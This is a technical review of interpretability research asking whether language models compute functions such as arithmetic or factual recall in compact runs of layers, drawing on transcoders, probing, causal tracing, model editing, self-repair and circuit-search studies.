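To trace circuits, researchers need features that stand for steps in a computation as well as for what the stream contains. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_l is the stream at layer l, the activities of that layer's features are

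a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

where JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, some wrote to every later layer, and most fell in between. When ten million features replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

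An attribution graph then shows how the features produce one particular output on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as "error nodes", which they leave unexplained. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The researchers draw each contribution as an arrow and keep only the most influential ones.

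For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, with the tens digit still right. Hardly any features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. If a compact unit in the middle of the stack did the whole sum, features for the answer should appear where that unit ends. Haiku may differ from the models Ng studied, and Ng's questions were much harder, so this is only mild evidence against a "math organ".

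Cross-layer features shorten the paths through the graphs. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with transcoders trained on each layer separately. For a different prompt, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with separate transcoders. Fewer steps probably explain most of that difference, because the features accounted for nearly the same share of the input to each important step with both methods, about 80% and 78%. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

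But a shorter graph can describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. The separate transcoders' graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the model works as the separate transcoders' graph describes, removing "Copenhagen" from the residual stream at layer 5 would change what later MLPs write. In the cross-layer version, the removal wouldn't change the layer 1 features' contributions to later layers, because those would already be fixed.

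For the same reason, a cross-layer graph is a poor guide to where a function is. It tends to place a feature at the earliest layer from which the transcoder can predict the later outputs, even if ten more layers have to keep amplifying it. Strengthening such a feature by adding its direction at every layer may also count its effect twice, because the model itself amplifies each addition.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for this problem by making small changes to both the model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Separate transcoders for each layer did about as well on direction, so this test doesn't show that cross-layer features are less faithful overall. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) likewise found little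 difference between the two designs as replacements for the MLPs of an image model. Letting a feature write to several layers helps in drawing graphs, but this doesn't establish that the model's own features work that way.

### Attention features across layers

Attention might also spread one operation over several components. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first studied single layers of an 18-layer model. They trained a dictionary whose features could move information through any combination of a layer's attention heads, the parallel units that each determine which tokens to draw information from. When they restricted each feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The restricted features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. This is fairly strong evidence that heads in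 the same layer carry out operations jointly.

Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on attention heads' value vectors, which hold the information each head can pass on from a token. One autoencoder covered layer 4, another layer 10, and a third both. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention features span layers, although they describe all their results as preliminary.

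Features that persist across layers could explain much of the reduction in active features. A head computes its value vector from the residual stream at the same token, so a feature that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in the value vectors of both layers. Two separate autoencoders would count that feature twice, while a joint one would count it once. If every feature were shared, this alone would halve the number of active features. The researchers also chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Two randomly chosen layers might have less in common.

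The result is still hard to reconcile with compact units, because layers 4 and 10 do similar work with five other layers between them. To test whether they share a single operation or repeat it, someone could disable the induction heads in layer 4 alone, in layer 10 alone, and in both. If each layer supplies part of the same result, disabling either set should weaken copying, and disabling both should weaken it by roughly the sum of the two effects. If layer 10 only repeats what layer 4 has done, disabling either set alone should have little effect on copying.

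## What probing and patching can say about where a function is

Most claims that a model reasons or does arithmetic in particular layers rest on methods simpler than dictionaries. Researchers train a probe to read some property from the residual stream at each layer, or they use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Both methods produce a curve across the layers, but the peak of that curve is not necessarily the location of the function.

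### What a probe can read

A probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose a probe at layer 20 can tell with 95% accuracy whether a problem calls for addition or subtraction. An earlier layer may have computed this property. If layer 6 wrote it into the stream and no later layer removed it, probes will succeed at every layer from 6 onwards.

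The layer where accuracy first rises is a better guide, but a probe can also succeed before the model has finished the computation. If the residual stream has one coordinate for x and another for y, each either 0 or 1, a probe that adds them and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 gives x AND y correctly every time, even if the model computes it ten layers later or never does. If three layers each contribute a third of a feature, a sensitive probe may detect the feature after the first of them.

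A probe may also read a feature that the next layer erases. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's update tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The next layer reversed the previous update almost entirely in some directions and reinforced it in others.

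This pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and numbers and dates triggered it more often than ordinary words did. Dividing the layers anywhere in that region separates some layer from the one that corrects it, which makes a block of layers less self-contained. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for the property, deleted from the vectors the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had the model predict from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

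They studied a 12-layer version of BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. With the words visible and nothing removed, it named the right word about 94% of the time. The table shows what happened when they removed four properties from the last layer:

| Property | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
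|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but BERT's final prediction did not depend on them. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries show that probes can detect a property that the model doesn't use for its final prediction.

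The researchers also removed properties from each layer in turn. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, probes detected its part of speech most accurately in the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Looking only at where probe accuracy peaked would therefore have missed layer 3. When the word was visible, probes could detect its part of speech at every layer, and removal did the most damage at layer 11.

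Even a removal test doesn't show where the model computed the property. If removing it at layer 3 lowers performance, some later step uses the property, but any earlier layer could have supplied it. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because later layers can recover what was removed. When the words were visible, removing part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 percentage points. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may have rebuilt the property from what remained, or attention may have brought it back from other tokens.

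### Restoring a fact in a damaged run

Patching intervenes in the computation directly. The best-known example is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
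2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The model continues from there.

The effect of the restored vector is

P("Seattle" in restored run) − P("Seattle" in corrupted run)

Corrupting tokens with noise shows that the answer depends on them. Restoring a clean vector shows that it carries enough information to recover some of the answer even though the rest of the run is damaged, but not that the layer computed that information. The vector after layer 15 contains every update up to that point, so restoring it restores the work of all the earlier layers at that token. Restoring the clean input vectors would recover the answer completely, but that wouldn't show that the model stores the Space Needle's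 location there.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports the same pattern for reasoning, in an experiment where GPT-oss-20B judged whether a solution was valid. Patching in activations from an invalid answer at early layers often changed the verdict, because patching that early is almost the same as replacing the text. Patching also changed the verdict fairly often at layers where a probe could read validity well. Together, the patching and probe results are good evidence that the model uses the validity information at those layers, though an earlier layer may have produced it.

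Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

In a further, more informative experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but kept the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while the effect of vectors from higher layers depended little on the MLPs. So the MLPs in between must do some essential processing of the subject's name. They concluded that middle MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

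They proposed that the order of the middle layers has no special role, and conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, so their conclusion does not describe an indivisible unit. In Ng's recipe, by contrast, each layer performs a different step and the order is essential.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by editing one MLP. They treated the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table, in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector v containing facts about it. ROME replaces W with

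Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk gives the new v. The matrix C records which inputs are common in ordinary text, and it helps keep the edit from disturbing other entries. On a test of 10,000 questions, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It was natural to take this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and edited the fact at the same layers. They scored edits mainly by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that each edit achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.81/0.90 = 0.9.

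If tracing locates facts and edits work best where the fact is, large tracing effects should go with successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
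| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's results left little for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so scores for different facts edited at the same layer could hardly differ. But Hase and colleagues ran the comparison with four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Of the remaining 41.5%, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the task was to recover the correct answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

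Hase and colleagues suggested that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing shows where someone can override it. They did not conclude that tracing is wrong. They wrote that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," which surprised them because they thought rearranging layers would badly damage a model. Later shuffling experiments by Sun and colleagues make this less surprising, at least for the middle layers.

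The same distinction applies to layer blocks. Improving a model's arithmetic by changing layers 45 to 51 shows that changes there can affect arithmetic, but the model may still do most of its arithmetic elsewhere.

Several later studies seem more favourable to tracing, but they mostly compare averages. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the average tracing effect and the average success of edits across the layers of a model called LLaDA. In another model, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also reports better edits at layers with larger average effects. None of this contradicts Hase and colleagues, because middle layers can be a good choice on average even if tracing a particular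 fact gives no further help in choosing where to edit it.

The practical benefit of choosing layers by tracing also looks modest. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways to choose which layers of Gemma 3 to edit. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. On a harder test of whether the edit carried over to related questions, the scores were 75.0 and 70.9.

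Tracing can also give different locations for one fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored at a fixed location, rewording the prompt should not change the result. The title of another patching study, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), states a conclusion that is nearly the opposite of compact storage.

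### Restoring several neighbouring layers at once

When Meng and colleagues traced MLP outputs, they restored a window of several neighbouring layers rather than a single layer. This method can find only groups of consecutive layers. If the important layers are 5, 15 and 25, no window of five layers contains more than one of them. A window can also make a single important layer look like a block. If only layer 15 matters, the five windows centred on layers 13 to 17 all contain it, so the curve shows a plateau five layers wide.

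Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the window contributes. They compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring MLPs of GPT-2 XL at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

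They offer two explanations. The layers in a window may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, as a functional unit would. Or the window may block more of the corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the restored layers.

The scale of measurement can also create a gap between the effect of restoring several layers together and the sum of their single effects. Suppose the corrupted run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, and restoring each of five layers multiplies its odds by 2.7. Restoring one layer adds about 0.0017 to the probability, so the five single effects total 0.0085. Restoring all five adds about 0.12, nearly fifteen times as much, even though their effects on the odds are independent. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda usually found a gap of at least 20% across different measures, including one based on the model's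 raw scores instead of probabilities.

A fairer test of whether consecutive layers form a unit would also restore sets of five scattered layers from the same region, chosen so that their single-layer effects add up to the same total as those of the consecutive five. If neighbouring layers form a unit, restoring them together should work better than restoring a scattered set.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a swap, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", which gives the model an ordinary sentence. The clear peak near layer 16 mostly disappeared, and peaks with noise were two to five times higher than peaks with swaps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise.

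### A circuit with known parts

Patching can also work on components smaller than layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to trace how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads. The circuit they found contains 26 of the 144 heads:

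| Type of head | Layers | Number | Work in this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | 2 | Record "John" at the word that follows it |
| Induction | 5, 6 | 4 | Use that record to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | 4 | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9, 10 | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
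| Negative name-mover | 10, 11 | 2 | Lower the score of the copied name |
| Backup name-mover | 9, 10, 11 | 8 | Mostly copy names when the usual name-movers are missing |

The circuit has heads in every layer except layer 1, so the only run of consecutive layers that contains all of it is the entire model, and more than four-fifths of the model's heads are outside the circuit. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and three weaker ones, does the task about as well. It still spans layers 0 to 10, which contain 119 other heads.

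Some individual steps are more compact. For instance, all four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. But they use information that a duplicate-token head wrote in layer 0, and they share their two layers with 20 other heads, so removing those layers would remove the whole S-inhibition step and much else. The previous-token and induction heads are not specific to the task either, because they also track repetition in sequences of random tokens.

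Wang and colleagues tested this circuit by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", so it is fairly faithful, but it is probably not complete. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences almost as large as the original preference, so other circuits may also perform the task. They also left the MLPs in place. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail.

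Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The task is a clear counterexample to the idea that functions in general occupy short runs of layers. It is weaker evidence about reasoning units in an 80-layer model, because GPT-2 small is tiny and the task only requires copying the right name.

### Later layers that compensate for damage

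Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they disabled all three name-movers. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. From that ablation alone, a researcher might have concluded that the name-movers were unimportant.

This kind of self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared how much each layer's update directly raises the score of the predicted token with how far the score fell when they ablated the layer. For attention in the middle layers, changes later in the model made up for about 70% of the loss. An attention layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the score would therefore appear, under ablation, to contribute only about 0.3.

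Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, whose contributions grew. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads to develop.

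Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, even when they ablated only one attention head. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. Multiplying every result of an ablation study by a standard factor therefore can't correct for self-repair.

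Some self-repair needs no backup component at all. Models rescale the residual stream before computing the final scores, and removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If the amplification is r, a token's score changes by

(r − 1) × original score + r × change in the head's direct contribution

If the original score is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and r = 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

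Layers 45 to 51 may do arithmetic in the intact model even if the model can still do arithmetic without them. Researchers can check this by holding the outputs of later layers at their original values during the ablation, which prevents those layers from compensating. Self-repair also makes it hard for a layer block to meet the third condition for a separable function, because predicting the effect of removing the block requires knowing how later layers will respond.

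### Recent claims about reasoning and arithmetic

Since 2025, several studies have linked mathematical reasoning to particular layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that ablating certain layers in Llama and Qwen models badly damages their mathematical ability, while no layers are as important for factual recall. The same layers remained critical after further training, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one checkpoint.

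The contrast with factual recall is less convincing. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in that kind of task, so a layer could contribute a lot to recall without appearing critical. The layers critical for mathematics were also the ones that changed the model's representations most. Skipping such a layer gives the next one an unusual input, and the resulting errors could do more harm in a long calculation than in a one-word answer.

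*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to models that process images and text, and places most of the reasoning in the late layers. But every answer passes through the late layers, whether or not it requires reasoning. A useful control would be a task with written answers of the same length but no mathematics. The study describes its regions as a frame of reference without precise boundaries.

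Another approach is to freeze some layers during training. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) describes a 32-layer Phi-3 model trained this way on misleading rules. With its deep layers frozen, the model learned the rules on the training material but largely failed to apply them to word problems. The paper concludes that deep layers are responsible for reasoning with such rules. The experiment shows where training can make a change that carries over to new problems. This may differ from where the original model does the computation, as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

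The strongest case for a compact run of layers comes from simple arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), patching at the last token suggests that the model identifies the required operation in layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers in layers 15 and 16, and starts to calculate at layer 18. These three steps occur in order within six layers, which resembles Ng's recipe. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also places the numbers' arrival at layers 15 and 16 in this model, and at layer 28 or 39 in others.

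The agreement is good evidence about when the numbers reach the last token, but weaker evidence that layers 13 to 18 do the whole calculation. Patching the stream after layer 18 restores everything gathered at that token so far, so a correct answer shows that the necessary information is there, but later layers may still do much of the calculation. Earlier layers may also process each number at its own token before attention moves it. *Modular Arithmetic* searches for arithmetic circuits only in layers where the numbers have already reached the last token, so its results can't show whether important processing happens before that.

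These experiments also do not show that layers 13 to 18 in Llama 3 8B are specific to arithmetic. Different kinds of reasoning shared the same layers in the larger models that Han and colleagues tested, and they may share these layers too.

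## Whether a task has one circuit and whether tasks share circuits

Anyone who looks for the layer block that does arithmetic assumes that arithmetic has one circuit and that most other tasks don't use it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with programs that search for circuits.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits that can each do the same task alone. They treated GPT-2 small as a network of about 32,500 edges, where an edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one. Their search program gives every edge a switch and learns which switches to turn off. It minimises

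loss = error on the task + λ_1 × (edges kept) + λ_2 × (success of the model without the circuit) + λ_3 × (edges shared with earlier circuits)

The last term, which they added, pushes each search away from edges that earlier searches chose. They then test a circuit by setting all other edges to zero.

They used this method on the indirect-object task, where the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John":

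| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, or 4.1%. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the last term, circuits found from two random starting points overlapped by 18.5–26.4%. Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy.

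The 4.1% overlap is small, but A and B share twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would (about 46). Their overlap in heads and MLPs is 64%, compared with about 54% for random choices, so they differ mainly in the connections between components.

The overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to pick the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the variety therefore arises because many different circuits can pass the easier test.

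These results are a problem for anyone who uses a single circuit to locate a function. In one pair of grammar circuits, the first had most of its attention edges around layers 6 and 7, while the second spread them more evenly and used later layers more. A researcher who found only the first circuit might have taken those two layers for a grammar unit.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the indirect-object task. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. They take this as evidence that the task has no common core, but 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and those 11 edges alone were enough to solve the task with over 90% accuracy.

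A circuit of just three edges reached 86.7%. The edges run from the input to the MLP in layer 0, from that MLP to the value input of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output, so even a circuit this small connects distant layers.

The head probably works by a shortcut. It receives no information that would direct its attention, so it should attend equally to every token. Wang and colleagues had identified it as a negative name-mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. Because "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the score for "John" falls more. In the full model, the head does receive information that directs its attention, so a circuit can give the right answers alone without showing how the model normally finds them.

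Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, and removing any one edge breaks the chain. With the three edges excluded, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It found good circuits when the researchers split the task by word order, but splitting makes the task easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the answer is always the second name, and a circuit can find it by position without detecting the repetition.

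### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a task should have many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for "Mary". Then two edges that add 2 and 1 have the same total effect as two that add 1.5 each. A large network has so many combinations of edges that some should have nearly equal totals despite sharing few edges. If the model prefers "Mary" by a large enough margin, the small difference won't change its answer.

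The argument makes the strong assumptions that there is no normalization and that an edge's contribution does not depend on which other edges are present. Kim and Lim's measurements make the second assumption doubtful, since they found that one layer often changes the next layer's update by more than half.

The network must also have more combinations of removable parts than there are distinguishable patterns of scores. In the theorem's simplified version of GPT-2 small, the removable parts are 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which allow 2^156 combinations. With 100 prompts and two names to score on each, there are at least 2^200 patterns, so the condition isn't met and the argument doesn't apply. Treating individual edges as the removable parts gives many more combinations, which makes the condition easier to meet.

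Two circuits with equal totals agree with each other, but both could disagree with the full model. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret this variety differently. They suspected that a search program can return different circuits even when the model does the same thing each time. Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.

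To test this, Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

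The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and all five models had one.

The researchers then checked whether edges found in only one condition help only there. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and calculated

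transfer = (average gain in the other conditions) / (gain in its own condition)

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and 73.3 in the other conditions, so the transfer was 97%. The lowest transfer was 81%, in the smallest model. Edges found only with rare tokens therefore help almost as much with common tokens. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions did essentially as well as the full circuits.

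A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave transfers of 94–99%. Makou and colleagues conclude that each search selects one of many workable sets of edges from the same mechanism.

They also copied residual-stream vectors between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. This is weaker evidence because the copying worked best near the end of each model, where the vector may contain little more than the finished answer.

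### Two routes through the same layers

High transfer is informative only if these tests can detect two different mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

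Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, and the researchers established it before they searched for any circuits. The searches then gave these averages:

| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
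|---|---|---|
| Overlap in edges | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy when tested on the other circuit's prompts | about 100% | 57.7% |

Since the test has two answers, 57.7% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer of about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as different as these. It might miss two mechanisms that differ in only one step.

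Like the kinds of reasoning that Han and colleagues tested, copying and recall are separate functions that share layers. They depend on different components, but both sets are in layers 1 to 3.

### What would decide between the two readings

The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Makou and colleagues never pushed their circuits to differ, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether A and B compute the same intermediate results. A search can clearly return several working circuits for one task, but it is less clear that the model contains several independent mechanisms.

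Chen and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that circuits A and B are independent. When they removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were an independent route to the answer, the model should still have solved the task. Perhaps both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or perhaps removing A disturbs the rest of the model so much that B's signal is lost, especially since the search favours circuits whose removal does great damage.

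Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish these explanations. A control run could instead remove 96 of B's other edges that are about as important. If B still works without the shared edges, the case for two independent mechanisms becomes much stronger.

Another test would combine A's edges in the first six layers with B's edges in the last six. The hybrid should often work if A and B are two selections from one mechanism, because B's later edges should then be able to use what A's earlier edges produce, and it should usually fail if they are different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues likewise say that only removing several circuits in a targeted way could show that a model has truly parallel pathways.

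### What two tasks can share

The second assumption concerns different tasks, which can share parts of a model in three ways:

- They share a layer if each uses some component in it. One task might use head 3 and the other head 9, with no weights in common.
- They share a component if both use the same head or MLP.
- They share a weight direction if the component also reads or writes the same direction for both tasks.

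Two circuits overlap if they share a component, but not if they only share a layer. Even when they share a component, the two tasks may use different directions within it. If those directions are at right angles, deleting one task's direction from the component's input weights does not affect the other task.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with one called Colored Objects. A typical prompt in the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads, and identified the most important heads for each task by patching:

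| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Largely the same heads |
| Guide the later heads | Three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 mark the wrong name | Three content-gatherer heads in layers 11 and 12 bring in the question |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, mainly in layers 15 to 19 | Largely the same heads |
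| Lower the wrong answer | One negative mover head in layer 19 | Not important |

Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 are in both, whereas random circuits of the same size would share about two. At the step where the tasks differ, they use different heads in neighbouring layers. Both sets include heads in layer 12, so removing layers would not separate the tasks even at this step.

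A shared head could still do unrelated work in each task. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium, which answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly and usually erred by choosing another colour from the list. When they forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention gives those heads information about the right answer, so the accuracy gain alone is not impressive. But the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, just as they do with wrong names. This suggests that the mover heads respond to the same signal in both tasks, so the tasks probably share weight directions as well as heads.

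Merullo and colleagues' explanation for the model's errors resembles the one Biran and colleagues gave for two-step questions. Information about which object the question concerns may reach the last token too late for the inhibition heads to use, so a second pass could help. Running layers 11 to 13 twice could test this idea.

Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so their circuits may overlap more than those of most pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Similar answers can also make circuits look alike. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that symbolic prompts and prompts in ordinary language use some of the same heads. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might process the evidence or only prepare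 the answer.

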